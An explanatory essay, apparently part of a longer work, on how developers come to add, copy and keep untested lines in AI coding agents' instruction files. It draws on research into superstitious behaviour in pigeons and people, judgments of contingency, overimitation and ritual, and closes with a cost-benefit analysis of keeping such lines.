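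Developers who hold the theory about capitals usually also believe that emphasis works only when it is rare. They would expect line 7 to lose its advantage if all eight lines of the shop's file were in capitals. A developer who believes only the first part of the theory would expect every line to benefit.

The theory about the middle could refer to the middle of the instruction file or the middle of the whole prompt. The file is close to the start of the prompt, and the agent's tool output accumulates after it during a long session, so the file's last line ends up far from the end of what the model receives. If models give more weight to the beginning and end of the whole prompt, moving a line within a short file should make little difference. Repeating a rule at the bottom of the file makes sense only if position within the file also matters.

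The belief in short files fits what several developers told Liang and colleagues. Eight had seen a prompt get worse during development, often after they added requirements, and one said that earlier instructions would suddenly "deactivate". But another noticed this especially when instructions conflicted or overlapped. Longer files have more room for conflicts, so developers could be blaming length for problems that contradictions cause. To separate the two, a developer would have to add lines unrelated to the rule being tested.

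The post *AGENTS.md is the wrong conversation* (2026), on the site Conffab, states the naming theory clearly: "whatever you put in context becomes more likely to happen". Its example is tRPC, a tool for connecting the parts of a web application, which a developer might mention just in case. The post also says that `AGENTS.md` goes in the developer messages, but Codex CLI puts it in a user message. As with the valve theory, the prediction could be right even though part of the explanation is wrong.

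Taken literally, the naming theory would make line 7 harmful, because the line names the folder that the agent should leave alone. The belief that prohibitions backfire has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the agent edits `generated/` more often with the line than without it, so the instruction effect has the wrong sign. In the weak version, a positive instruction, such as "Change the templates instead", would only work better than the prohibition. Two of the 20 developers avoided negations, which fits both versions. A single edit to the folder despite line 7 would not support either version.

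### When there is no theory

Some lines have no such belief behind them. A developer may begin every file with "You are a senior engineer" because that is how prompts usually begin. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of prompts in published software, which found that they tend to start with a role for the model, followed by instructions, context, the output format and examples. Copying this order without any notion of what the role does is a ritual, but a developer who includes the role because they think it steers the model towards expert code is acting on a folk theory. Conffab describes early prompts as "magical incantations" that people were sure would help.

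One way to tell whether a line reflects a theory or a ritual is to ask its author what would go wrong without it, and why. An author who answers "It would write beginner's code, because nothing would point it to the expert examples it learned from" has a theory, while one who answers "I've always put it there" does not. The developer who followed best practices because the experts must know better was somewhere in between, trusting that a reason existed without knowing what it was.

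Developers can test a ritual too, but the result gives them little evidence about any other line. A folk theory connects cases, so a result for one line is evidence about others. If capitals made no difference to line 7 over many runs, developers would have reason to doubt them elsewhere in the file. If capitals did help, developers could use the theory to choose which other lines to try them on.

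A theory loses this advantage when the person who holds it explains away every failure. Bill, who thought of the thermostat as an accelerator, remembered that his parents' furnace used to switch itself on and off at night. He decided that some thermostats must be more sophisticated and kept the valve theory for the rest. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had worked out the feedback idea during the interview, then forgotten it, and had probably gone back to using the dial as before. Similarly, a developer who believes that capitals make an agent follow an instruction may decide, when the agent edits `generated/` despite them, that the line needed a second "NEVER".

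## How occasional success teaches false rules

Suppose the developer adds the second "NEVER", and in the next session the agent leaves `generated/` alone. It is natural to connect the two. Psychologists have studied this kind of situation since the 1940s, first with hungry pigeons and later with students, by giving rewards regardless of what the subjects did. They use the term reinforcement for the process in which a reward makes the behaviour before it more frequent.

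### Pigeons fed by a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor. Skinner had seen none of these habits to any noticeable degree before the feeding began.

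Skinner thought that a bird tended to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared. If the next meal comes soon enough, the bird is probably doing the same thing again, which strengthens the habit. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop, in which each accidental pairing makes another more likely. Long gaps should weaken the loop, because the bird does many other things in the meantime. Skinner did find that an interval of 15 seconds worked much better than one of a minute.

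Skinner compared his pigeons to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists an arm after releasing the ball. He noted that the bowler's twist resembles a movement that does steer the ball while it is still in the hand, unlike a card player's ritual, which can take almost any form. Most doubtful lines in instruction files look more like the bowler's twist. A human colleague might well respond to "Think step by step" or to a word in capitals, so a developer has some reason to try them before seeing them work. Accidental success would then only have to explain why the line stays in the file.

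### A closer look at the birds

Skinner's paper contains one recorded curve, from one bird, and otherwise relies on description. Staddon and Simmelhag measured much more in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971). They fed four pigeons regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged 8 seconds, with 64 feedings a day. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, so the researchers could work out what each bird was doing in every second between feedings.

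Soon after eating, the birds turned in quarter circles, flapped their wings or paced along the wall. These activities varied from bird to bird and rarely coincided with food. As the next meal approached, the birds settled into a different activity and kept it up until the food came. Eventually, all four birds spent this time pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

Skinner's theory does not easily explain how the birds came to peck. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so they were usually doing that when food arrived. Accidental reward should have strengthened the habit, but the birds dropped it abruptly. One bird did not peck in any of its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. Staddon and Simmelhag thought that food itself makes pigeons peck, and that they start pecking whenever food is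 due. They admitted that this did not cover every case. One of their birds kept its head in the feeder until after they had changed the feeding schedule.

*Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews nine experiments after which Timberlake and Lucas also rejected accidental reward as the explanation for pigeons' habits. Nearly all their pigeons turned away from the hopper after eating and came back partway through the interval. Then they stepped about, bobbed their heads and pressed their breasts against the wall. If accidental rewards had shaped these habits, the birds should have differed more from one another. Pigeons make similar turns when they search a field for grain. Chickens fed on the same kind of schedule almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do.

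Skinner stood by his account, later writing, "I am quite sure of my original observation" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*). He had repeated the experiment many times, often in front of a lecture audience. *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans* (Ono, 1990) also questions whether the later pigeon studies replicate Skinner's, because they concentrate on behaviour that has already settled. But Staddon and Simmelhag recorded the early sessions too, and their best evidence against Skinner comes from those sessions.

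The pigeon work therefore shows that free food leads to regular, energetic behaviour that has no effect on the food's delivery. The usual further claim, that coincidence determines which behaviour develops, is much more doubtful.

### Starting a habit and keeping it

Response-independent reward arrives whatever the subject does, and it can start a useless behaviour. Intermittent reinforcement is reward that follows a behaviour only some of the time, and it makes the behaviour last. Popular accounts often merge the two by saying that superstition comes from "intermittent reinforcement". An angler who catches a fish on one cast in thirty gets intermittent reinforcement, but casting is not superstitious, because the angler would not have caught the fish without it.

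Animals and people usually keep up a behaviour for longer after the rewards stop if it was rewarded only sometimes than if it was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. One explanation is that a subject used to long gaps between rewards has trouble telling the end of the rewards from another gap.

Both conditions applied to one of Skinner's birds, which had developed a hop from its right foot to its left while a clock fed it once a minute. The food came regardless of the hopping, and most hops were not followed by food. When Skinner turned the clock off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped. He had no comparison bird that got food after every hop, so he could not say how much of the persistence was due to the unrewarded hops. When he restarted the feeding, the hop returned. After he extinguished the hop a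 second time and restarted the clock, the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping.

The agent's success is likewise response-independent and intermittent when a developer adds a useless line to an instruction file. The agent would have succeeded without the line, but the developer can still credit the line for the success. Because the agent sometimes fails anyway, the developer has no particular reason to blame the line when a session goes badly.

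Sometimes a behaviour really does earn rewards at first, then stops affecting them. *Some Discriminative Functions of an Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972) describes an earlier experiment in which Herrnstein and Morse trained a pigeon for nine sessions to peck a disc for food, then fed it every 11 seconds whatever it did. Over the next 21 daily sessions, the pecking declined a little but stayed at a substantial level. Other researchers mostly got a different result. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the pecking fell in many experiments of this kind, often to nearly nothing.

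A line that an older model needed but its successor doesn't is in a similar position to that disc. The comparison with pigeons fails in one important way, though. Pecking takes effort, and a pigeon that loses the habit does something else. A line stays in a file without any effort, and to remove it someone has to open the file, decide that the line is useless and delete it. It can therefore stay for years after everyone has stopped believing in it.

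### Students with three levers

People are less prone to this kind of superstition than the pigeon story suggests. In *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, Ono (1987) put 20 undergraduates in a booth with three large levers and a counter. Points appeared on the counter at fixed or irregular intervals of 30 or 60 seconds, each with a red lamp and a short buzz. Three coloured signals also came on, with no consistent relation to the points. Ono didn't ask the students to do anything in particular.

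Three of the 20 participants developed lasting superstitions. One made a few short pulls on a lever and then long ones, and another touched many things in the booth. An irrelevant signal influenced the third's responses, a bias Ono classed as a sensory superstition. Most of the others did nothing consistent.

Chance reward made at most about one student in seven persistently superstitious. The figure might be higher among developers, who want a particular result and have just changed something to get it, whereas Ono's students had no task. It might also be lower, because programmers spend much of their workday tracing effects to causes. We can't tell which is right from an experiment on twenty students pulling levers.

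Unlike pigeons, people can put a rule into words and then follow it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think this may explain some of the apparent superstition in human experiments, where participants notice a few coincidences, make up a rule to explain them and then act on it. If so, two or three coincidences may be enough to establish the behaviour, without reward gradually strengthening it. Once a developer writes the rule into a file, it no longer depends on anyone's memory.

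Ingvarsson and Fernandez also review an experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues that bears on prohibitions. Some participants had to keep the word "good" on a computer screen, and others had to stop the word "bad" from appearing, but a timer controlled the words. The participants most confident that they had found a method that worked were those trying to prevent "bad" when it appeared only once every six minutes or, in a second experiment, never. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that this measures what people said about their control, not what they did. But what people believe about their control matters a good deal for instruction files, because it helps determine which lines they keep.

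The same mistake is possible with line 7 of the shop's file, which forbids edits to `generated/`. If, without that line, the agent would touch the folder in one session out of fifty, more than half of all 30-session stretches would still pass without an incident. If the failure were rarer, even more stretches would pass without one, and the prohibition would look more effective.

### A useless button beside a useful one

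Skinner's pigeons and Ono's students got rewards that didn't depend on what they did. A developer's situation is slightly different, because when the developer asks for a page that lists overdue orders, the agent builds it because of the request. If a line in the instruction file is useless, it accompanies a request that works.

Morse and Skinner studied this arrangement in 1957. By Cuellar's account, they trained a pigeon to peck an orange disc, and the pecks earned food at irregular times, about once every 30 minutes on average. Once an hour, a blue light shone behind the disc for four minutes, on a schedule unrelated to the food. The rate of pecking still came to depend on the colour, rising under the blue light in some cases and dropping in others.

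Morse and Skinner attributed both results to chance. If food happens to come often while the light is on, the bird pecks faster during the light, which they called a "positive sensory superstition" (quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*, 2024). If food happens to be scarce during the light, the bird pecks more slowly, which they called a negative sensory superstition.

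Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons and a red light. Each bird pecked faster under the light at some stages and more slowly at others. One bird's response was fairly stable, while the other's went back and forth. Cuellar thought the slowing began as the birds' first reaction to the light and that accidental rewards then kept it going. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also question experiments of this type, because lighting up a disc shortly before food arrives can make pigeons peck it without any accidental reward for pecking. With so few birds and a rival explanation, this evidence is only suggestive.

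Developers would also form negative superstitions. Someone who has two bad sessions just after mentioning a certain library in the file might decide never to mention it again, and nobody reading the file would be able to see that superstition.

In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. Pressing the first earned a reward at irregular times, on average every 30 seconds, and pressing the second never earned anything. Most participants pressed both. Catania and Cutts reasoned that people often pressed the useless button just before a rewarded press on the useful one, so the reward seemed to follow both. To test this, they imposed a delay between any press on the second button and the next rewarded press on the first. Participants then pressed the second button less often or stopped pressing it.

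This is better evidence than the pigeon studies offer, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it. It isn't conclusive, because some other participants developed complicated superstitions even though the delay had applied to them from the start. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also point out that people may press a second button for reasons unrelated to reward.

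An added line in an instruction file is like the second button. The request produces the result, but the line is present too, so success follows both. Normal use of the file has no equivalent of the delay, so the developer can separate the line's effect from the request's only by removing the line.

### The missing half of the comparison

Psychologists measure the link between a supposed cause and an outcome much as the instruction effect does, by comparing cases with and without the cause. They call the difference the contingency, or delta P. For an agent's success, it is:

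delta P = (success rate with the line) − (success rate without the line)

A useless line has a delta P of zero, but it can still look good. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of sessions regardless of what is in the instruction file, and a developer adds a useless line after each of ten failures. If the developer keeps each line when the next session succeeds, six of the ten will stay in the file on average. A stricter developer who waits for two successes in a row would still keep between three and four on average.

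Even when a new line in the instructions has an effect, the next session is weak evidence of whether it helps or harms. Suppose the success rate is 60% without the line, and that a helpful line would raise it to 70% while a harmful one would lower it to 50%. The next session would succeed at least half the time with either line, so a developer couldn't tell from that one result which kind they had added.

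Because the developer adds each line right after a failure, the agent's return to its usual performance looks like an improvement caused by the new line. Statisticians call this return regression to the mean, and it affects any remedy that people try only when things have gone wrong.

More reliable agents would make these false lessons rarer but more persuasive. Suppose a developer adds a useless line to the instructions after every failure. If 60% of 100 sessions succeed, the developer adds 40 lines, and 24 of them seem to work in the next session. If 95% succeed, the developer adds only five lines, but nearly all of them seem to work.

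Now suppose that one of the lines has been in the file for 20 sessions, and that the developer also has a record of five sessions without it:

| | Agent succeeded | Agent failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the line | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Without the line | 3 | 2 | 60% |

If an agent succeeds in 12 of 20 sessions with a certain line in its instructions and in 3 of 5 sessions without it, delta P, the difference between the two success rates, is zero. (Five sessions would be far too few to measure a real success rate, but this example assumes the rates are exact.) The line was still present in 12 successful sessions, and those coincidences are easy to remember.

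Experiments on how people judge their control over outcomes suggest that people give such coincidences too much weight. In Jenkins and Ward's *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (1965), people chose between two buttons over a series of trials and then rated how much control they had over the result. Their ratings followed the number of successes much more closely than their actual control. In Alloy and Abramson (1979), students decided on each trial whether to press a button, and a green light then either came on or did not. When pressing made no difference, students who were not depressed still thought they had considerable control if the light came on in 75% of trials, but much less if it came on in 25%.

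Matute and colleagues later found that the frequency of the supposed cause matters too. In their usual task, people read records of patients, some of whom took an invented medicine. The patients recover equally often with or without it, but people believe in the medicine most strongly when recovery is common and most patients have taken it.

The same 25 sessions can be divided differently to show both effects:

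| Case | With the line | Without the line | Coincidences | Delta P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success common, line usually present | 12 successes, 8 failures | 3 successes, 2 failures | 12 | 0 |
| Success rare, line usually present | 4 successes, 16 failures | 1 success, 4 failures | 4 | 0 |
| Success common, line usually absent | 3 successes, 2 failures | 12 successes, 8 failures | 3 | 0 |
| Line that really helps | 12 successes, 8 failures | 1 success, 4 failures | 12 | 0.4 |

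The first and last cases differ only in the column for sessions without the line, so anyone who looks only at sessions with it can't tell a useless line from a very good one.

For most lines in real instruction files, that column is empty because developers leave a line in once they add it. There is then no success rate for sessions without the line, so delta P can't be calculated. A developer may fill the gap from memory, and the session they are most likely to remember is the failure that made them write the line. One failure and no successes give a success rate of zero. Compared with the 60% success rate since then, this makes a useless line appear to have a delta P of 0.6.

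Matute (1996) showed that people's own behaviour can cause this gap in their information. Participants who were trying to get a result responded at nearly every opportunity, so they never learned what would have happened otherwise and came to believe that they were in control. Other participants faced the same situation but were told to respond on only some of the trials, to find out how much control they had. Neither group had any control, and the second group judged this much more accurately. A developer who wants the overdue-orders page finished today is in the first group's position.

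### Lucky and unlucky images

None of these experiments involved prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the developer's case, with an experiment on image generators. Each of 1,893 American adults saw a target picture and had 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts. The best fifth earned a bonus. Participants used either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, and the model kept no memory from one prompt to the next.

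The same prompt gives a different image each time, so some participants got a better image than their prompt usually produced and others got a worse one. To measure this luck, Jahani and colleagues reran each prompt many times, calculated how close its images came to the target on average, and compared that average with the result for the one image the participant had seen. The participants could not tell whether a good image came from good wording or from luck.

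Getting a lucky image, one better than the prompt usually produced, led people to stay closer to their previous wording and to repeat the whole previous prompt inside the new one more often. They also wrote slightly more, about 0.3 words for each standard deviation of luck. The differences were clearest between people with lucky and unlucky images, and people whose image was about average did not differ reliably from the unlucky on any of these measures.

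The effect seems to have been short-lived, since luck on the first prompt made no detectable difference to how people wrote over the rest of the session. This fits Ono's result with the levers, where chance rewards could influence people but seldom left a lasting habit. In this task, though, every attempt needed a new prompt, so people could easily drop a lucky phrase. A developer who puts one into `AGENTS.md` makes it part of every later session without having to choose it again. The phrase would probably last longer there, but the experiment did not test this.

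Jahani and colleagues suggest that people who build on lucky results may be giving chance too much importance, but it's not clear that the participants were making a mistake. Those who had just been lucky did better on their next attempt than those who had been unlucky. People who improved an existing prompt in small steps also tended to get better results overall than people who kept starting afresh.

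Trial and error also taught the participants something true. Those with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than those with DALL-E 2. To see how much of this was due to the model alone, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which closed only about half the gap. The other half came from how the DALL-E 3 participants had learned to write prompts. Their prompts were 24% longer and just as dense in nouns and adjectives, so they apparently contained more description. The researchers found no significant benefit when they ran these prompts on DALL-E 2.

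The same way of learning can therefore produce a sound rule or a false one, and the learner may not notice the difference. Even a sound rule may hold for only one model. Participants also had good conditions for learning, since they saw the target beside every result and had at least ten attempts at the same task. Someone who maintains an instruction file sees a different task in each session and may wait hours or days before a line applies again.

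### What anyone has seen developers do

Direct evidence about developers supports two parts of this account. Additions far outnumber removals in the commit histories, and the developers interviewed by Liang and colleagues said they added rules after something had gone wrong. The interviews are self-reports, but they concern ordinary events that the developers had little reason to misremember.

The claim that chance successes cause developers to keep useless lines is an inference from the laboratory work on contingency and the fact that agents vary from run to run. It assumes that developers judge their files roughly as students judge buttons and medicines. This is plausible, particularly since luck affected how people reworded prompts in the image experiment, but those participants were members of the public making pictures. To test the idea on developers, a researcher would have to let them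 add lines that do nothing, arrange for some of them to get a lucky run straight afterwards, and count how many of the lines remained a month later. None of the studies described so far did this.

Nor can the commit histories supply the answer, since a superstition and an excellent instruction can leave exactly the same record.

Essays by developers, such as the post on Conffab, are personal accounts that help show which beliefs were in circulation. They are a poor guide to how common superstitions are now, because people can only write about a superstition once they have recognised it as one.

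## Why instructions are copied and kept without evidence

A superstition about agents can start with one developer's lucky run and spread to the files of people who never saw it. Sound instructions spread the same way, and they can outlast their reasons. Suppose an agent working on the online shop once ran `make reset`, which emptied the test database that the whole team shared. Someone sensibly added "NEVER run `make reset`" to the instruction file. Months later the team gave each developer a throwaway database, which made the command harmless and often useful, but nobody thought to remove the line. Then its author left the company, and a colleague copied the whole file into a second project that had no such command.

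Everyone in this invented story behaved reasonably. Anyone could copy the line from the file, but only a few people remembered why it was there, and they hadn't written the reason down.

### How a line gets from one project to another

More than a quarter of the lines in Jiang and Nam's sample of Cursor files were exact duplicates of other lines. Two developers could easily write the same short line independently. Longer matches suggest copying, though the count doesn't show who copied from whom.

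Public collections of templates, such as *awesome-cursorrules*, make instructions easy to copy. A template's author can't know where the API handlers are in a stranger's project, so templates will tend to contain lines that fit almost any project, like lines 1, 6 and 8 of the shop's file.

Instructions can also come from the tool itself. Claude Code and Codex CLI both have a command, `/init`, that makes the agent look through the project and draft an instruction file. The draft saves typing, and the developer can correct it. But a developer who accepts it unread adds many lines without having met a problem that any of them would solve. Much of the draft is also likely to consist of facts the agent could find again by looking through the project.

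Tips also spread on social media. In *I don't care about your magic prompts*, the software engineer Goedecke describes influencers who share the perfect prompt for every situation, with promises such as "this prompt will make you superhuman". He grants that small changes in wording can matter a surprising amount, but he doubts that a library of generic prompts would help him, because he would lose more by not writing for the exact situation than he would gain from better phrasing. The one real benefit he sees in the hype is that it alerts people to tasks they had never thought of giving to a model. This is one engineer's opinion about prompts typed for a single task, but the objection seems at least as strong for a line that goes into every session.

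Viral tips are also subject to selection bias. Suppose 1,000 developers try a useless line and 5% of them happen to get a strikingly good session straight afterwards. Those 50 people have a success to post about, and the other 950 don't. Someone could then read ten honest posts from ten different people, all recommending a line that does nothing.

The same instruction can appear in ten respected projects because all ten copied it from one template. A developer who finds it there may think ten teams learned it from experience, when it is the opinion of one author who may never have tested it.

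### Folklore in software teams

Programmers passed on untested rules long before they had agents. For *Folklore in Software Engineering*, Enoiu, Malm and Gay (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners in Sweden, most with more than 15 years of experience, about the beliefs, stories and routines in their workplaces. They also identified 15 items of folklore in earlier publications, such as the legend that some developers are ten times as productive as others.

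One of their examples closely resembles the `make reset` line. Some testers habitually paused or reset the system when testing software by hand, and teams later carried these habits over into automated tests. Enoiu and colleagues call the habits superstitions, though they did not measure whether any particular pause was still needed.

The interviewees also described reusing things without checking them because those things had worked elsewhere, which later led to costly rework. One complained that teams adopt a technology because a big company uses it, and asked, "do we really have their scaling problems?" At another workplace, the documentation showed who had written each piece of code, and people would not touch anything by a developer who had been there for fifteen years. One interviewee's colleagues refused to try certain ideas because someone had tried them about 25 years earlier.

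Newcomers seem to pick up many of their team's habits in their first weeks, from senior colleagues and informal conversation. Instruction files could make this easier, since new developers receive those habits in writing along with the code.

The study is based on twelve interviews, so it can show that such habits exist but not how common they are. The researchers recruited through their own networks, and none of the reported examples concerns an instruction file. Some interviewees valued folklore for workarounds and context that the official process left out.

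### Copying steps that do nothing

Overimitation is psychologists' term for copying steps that visibly contribute nothing to the goal. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Horner and Whiten first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who watched someone get a reward out of a transparent box. In later experiments, researchers also found it in adults and in several cultures. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out the steps they recognise as useless.

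Adults in a laboratory might copy everything only because they think the experimenter wants them to. To rule this out, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent puzzle box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor slid out the bolts on top of the box, pushed a stick into the hole beneath them and struck a false ceiling several times. None of these steps helped her reach the reward, a card inside the box. She then opened a door at the front, pulled the card out with the stick, laughed at what was written on it, put everything back and walked off.

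Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the card out themselves, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 people who had seen no demonstration did anything similar. Adults copied about as much as children did, and none of the participants realised they were in an experiment. The groups were not strictly random, because visitors who reached the box before the demonstration could begin went into the comparison group, but that can hardly explain a gap between 84% and 15%.

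People copy fewer useless actions when they have also seen a shorter method. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, showed adults a similar box, with up to five useless actions to copy. Participants who had watched two people use the long method copied an average of 3.7 of the five. Those who had watched one person use the long method and another use the short one copied 1.0. When three of four demonstrations used the long method, the average rose to 2.8.

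In that last condition, some participants saw three different people demonstrate the long method, and others saw one person do it three times. They averaged 3.2 and 2.4 useless actions respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of about 15. So repetition by one person may persuade people nearly as well as agreement among three, which would make the ten files copied from one template quite convincing.

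After the test, an experimenter pointed to a second box and casually asked the participant to check whether it contained a reward. Nearly all the copying disappeared, with the averages falling to 0.5 and 0.1. McGuigan and colleagues conclude that adults conform to the majority while they feel they are in an experiment. The zoo visitors copied without feeling that pressure, but they had seen only one method and had never opened the box themselves, whereas the participants with the second box had seen the short method and had already found the reward once.

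Developers who copy an instruction file are mostly in the same position as the zoo visitors. They see a long file in a successful project and have no short file to compare it with. An agent is also opaque, unlike the box, so they can't see which lines have no effect.

### Why elaborate procedures look effective

Some useless procedures are more persuasive than others. In *Evaluating ritual efficacy*, Legare and Souza (2012) studied simpatias, ritual recipes that many Brazilians use for everyday problems such as asthma, unemployment or an unfaithful partner. A typical one might call for coconut milk, a new white candle and a trip to a distant beach. The researchers wrote their own simpatias in pairs that differed in a single feature, such as the number of steps. Each participant saw one version from a pair and rated how well it would work, from 1 (most effective) to 10 (least effective).

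A preliminary study with 60 adults found no particular link between the invented rituals and particular problems, so the researchers could pair the two at random. The main ratings came from three groups:

| Versions compared | 80 Brazilian adults | 22 Brazilian believers | 68 US students |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps / fewer steps | 4.4 / 6.3 | 3.6 / 5.1 | 8.1 / 8.7 |
| More repetition / less repetition | 4.7 / 6.3 | 4.3 / 5.3 | 7.9 / 8.5 |
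| Stated time / no stated time | 4.0 / 5.1 | 3.6 / 4.8 | 7.3 / 7.6 (not reliable) |
| Religious icon / no icon | No reliable difference | 3.4 / 5.1 | 8.4 / 8.9 |

More steps and more repetition made a ritual seem more effective in all three groups. There is less evidence that exact details have this effect. Stating a time, such as the first day of the moon's last quarter, made a ritual seem more effective in Brazil but made no reliable difference in the United States. Stating an exact place or material made no reliable difference in the first group, and Legare and Souza did not test those features again.

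The American results are also weak. The students thought hardly any of the rituals would work, and the differences were about half a point on a ten-point scale. The analysis seems to have treated each student's three ratings of a feature as if they came from three people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

If the same tendency affects how people read instruction files, "List the risks, check the list twice, make the change, then check it again" will look more effective than "Think before you edit", regardless of what either instruction does. Nobody in these studies rated instructions for an agent. An agent can also carry out the extra steps, and rereading its work might catch an error, whereas a second candle does nothing for asthma. A long procedure may therefore deserve some of the extra confidence, but a reader can't tell how much from its length.

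### Ritual where results are uncertain

The best-known explanation of where rituals appear comes from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who lived among the Trobriand Islanders of Melanesia. In *Magic, Science and Religion*, he writes that the islanders used no magic when fishing in the inner lagoon, where they caught fish with poison, an easy and completely reliable method. On the open sea, where fishing was dangerous and the catch varied widely, they performed extensive rituals for safety and success. They also had sound practical knowledge of sailing and canoe building. Malinowski thought they turned to magic where their knowledge and skill no longer gave them control.

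In *Baseball Magic*, the anthropologist Gmelch applies the idea to professional baseball, which he played in the 1960s. Pitching and hitting depend heavily on luck. Even the best hitters get a hit only about once in three attempts, and a pitcher can play well and still lose. One outfielder picked up a scrap of paper on his way to his position, hit well that night, and picked up paper every night from then on.

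Baseball players also develop taboos, usually after exceptionally bad games. Gmelch once ate pancakes before a game in which he struck out three times. A few weeks later he ate them again, played terribly again, and gave them up for the season. Developers do much the same when they add a prohibition after one bad session, though they usually have a more plausible cause in mind. Players learn other taboos as children, without a bad game to prompt them, such as never mentioning a no-hitter (a game in which the pitcher has allowed no hits) while it is in progress.

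A pitcher with a long game-day routine explained why he kept every part of it: "You can't really tell what's most important so it all becomes important." A team whose agent works fairly well with a 200-line instruction file likewise can't tell which lines matter most, so it keeps them all. Deleting a line is also a personal risk, because colleagues may blame whoever deleted it if the agent fails the next day, while nobody gets blamed for leaving an existing line in place.

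Baseball players drop rituals, and most deliberately change their routines in a slump. Commit histories suggest that developers whose agents do badly are more inclined to add a line to their instructions than to drop one.

Malinowski and Gmelch could not isolate the effect of uncertainty because they observed people in natural settings, where it occurs alongside danger, high stakes and group tradition. An experiment by Legare and Souza came closer to isolating it. Participants who had first worked with words about randomness were more likely to rate simpatias as effective, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP).

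The theory predicts that instruction files will contain more ritual for tasks where agents are unreliable than for tasks they nearly always get right. Counting the lines for each task could not confirm this on its own, because teams also have the most reason to write useful instructions where agents often fail.

### The case for copying what nobody understands

People who copy without understanding can still end up with very good tools. In an experiment in Lille, university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight on each of its four spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each had five attempts. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements of the weights and the speed each produced.

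The average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first students in each chain to about 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. Students in each chain kept what worked and passed it on without needing to know why it worked, and their understanding did not improve. After their attempts, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct predictions, and the fifth averaged 4.5.

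In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels got faster at about the same rate as before. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Students who inherited a theory covering only one of the two relevant factors tended to experiment only with that factor, and they understood it better but the other factor worse. A reason attached to a line in an instruction file lets later readers see when the line is out of date, but a mistaken reason may similarly direct their attention to the wrong thing.

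Evolutionary biology offers a more general defence. An animal in long grass can't tell which rustling sounds come from a predator. Running from every rustle wastes a little energy each time, but ignoring the wrong one is fatal, so the animal may do best to run every time. Acting on a weak association can be worthwhile when acting takes little effort and the possible benefit is large.

For a line in an instruction file, the rule is to keep it if

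p × b > c

where p is the probability that the line works, b is what it saves if it does, and c is what it costs either way. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a line saves 20 minutes a month. Its expected benefit is 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute. If reading and maintaining the line costs half a minute a month, the developer should keep it, even though it is 95% likely to be useless.

Testing the line would be a poor use of time. If a perfect test showed that the line was useless, the developer would save half a minute a month by deleting it. The chance of that result is 95%, so the expected saving is 0.475 minutes a month. A one-hour test would take more than ten years to save the time spent on it. On these invented but not absurd figures, a developer who keeps the line without testing it is behaving rationally.

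### Where the defence fails

The wheels got faster because every student saw the result of every attempt, on the same track, and could return to a better arrangement. A developer who copies an instruction file from a public project gets no record of how agents did with and without it. The project's GitHub stars show that people like the software, but they are a very indirect measure of its instruction file. Copying also improves instructions only if developers discard the bad variants, and they remove lines far less often than they add them.

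The calculation for a single line also depends on a value of p that nobody has measured. If the true chance is 2%, the expected benefit falls to 0.4 minutes and the line is no longer worth keeping. The formula also leaves out harm. If there is a 3% chance that the line misleads the agent and wastes 20 minutes a month, the original expected benefit of 1 minute falls to 0.4. Xu and Wu's broken test projects show that an outdated line can do that much damage or more.

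Small benefits add up over a long file, just as small delays do. A hundred independent lines like the one above would take 50 minutes a month and save 100 on average. The common objection that the delays add up is right when the lines' benefits overlap. Suppose all the lines target the same mistake, which wastes 20 minutes a month, and one working line is enough to prevent it. Each new line then helps only if all the earlier ones have failed. By the fifteenth line, the expected saving has fallen to 0.49 minutes a month, just under the half minute the line takes. This could easily happen in a file where people add another warning each time the agent repeats an error. The objection is also right if lines interfere with one another, because each addition then takes more time than the last.

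Models change too. If a new model halves the chance that the agent needs the line, p falls to 2.5%, and the expected benefit only equals the cost. After another such change, the benefit is less than the cost. The team won't see this in the file, and whoever worked out that the line was worth keeping has probably moved on.

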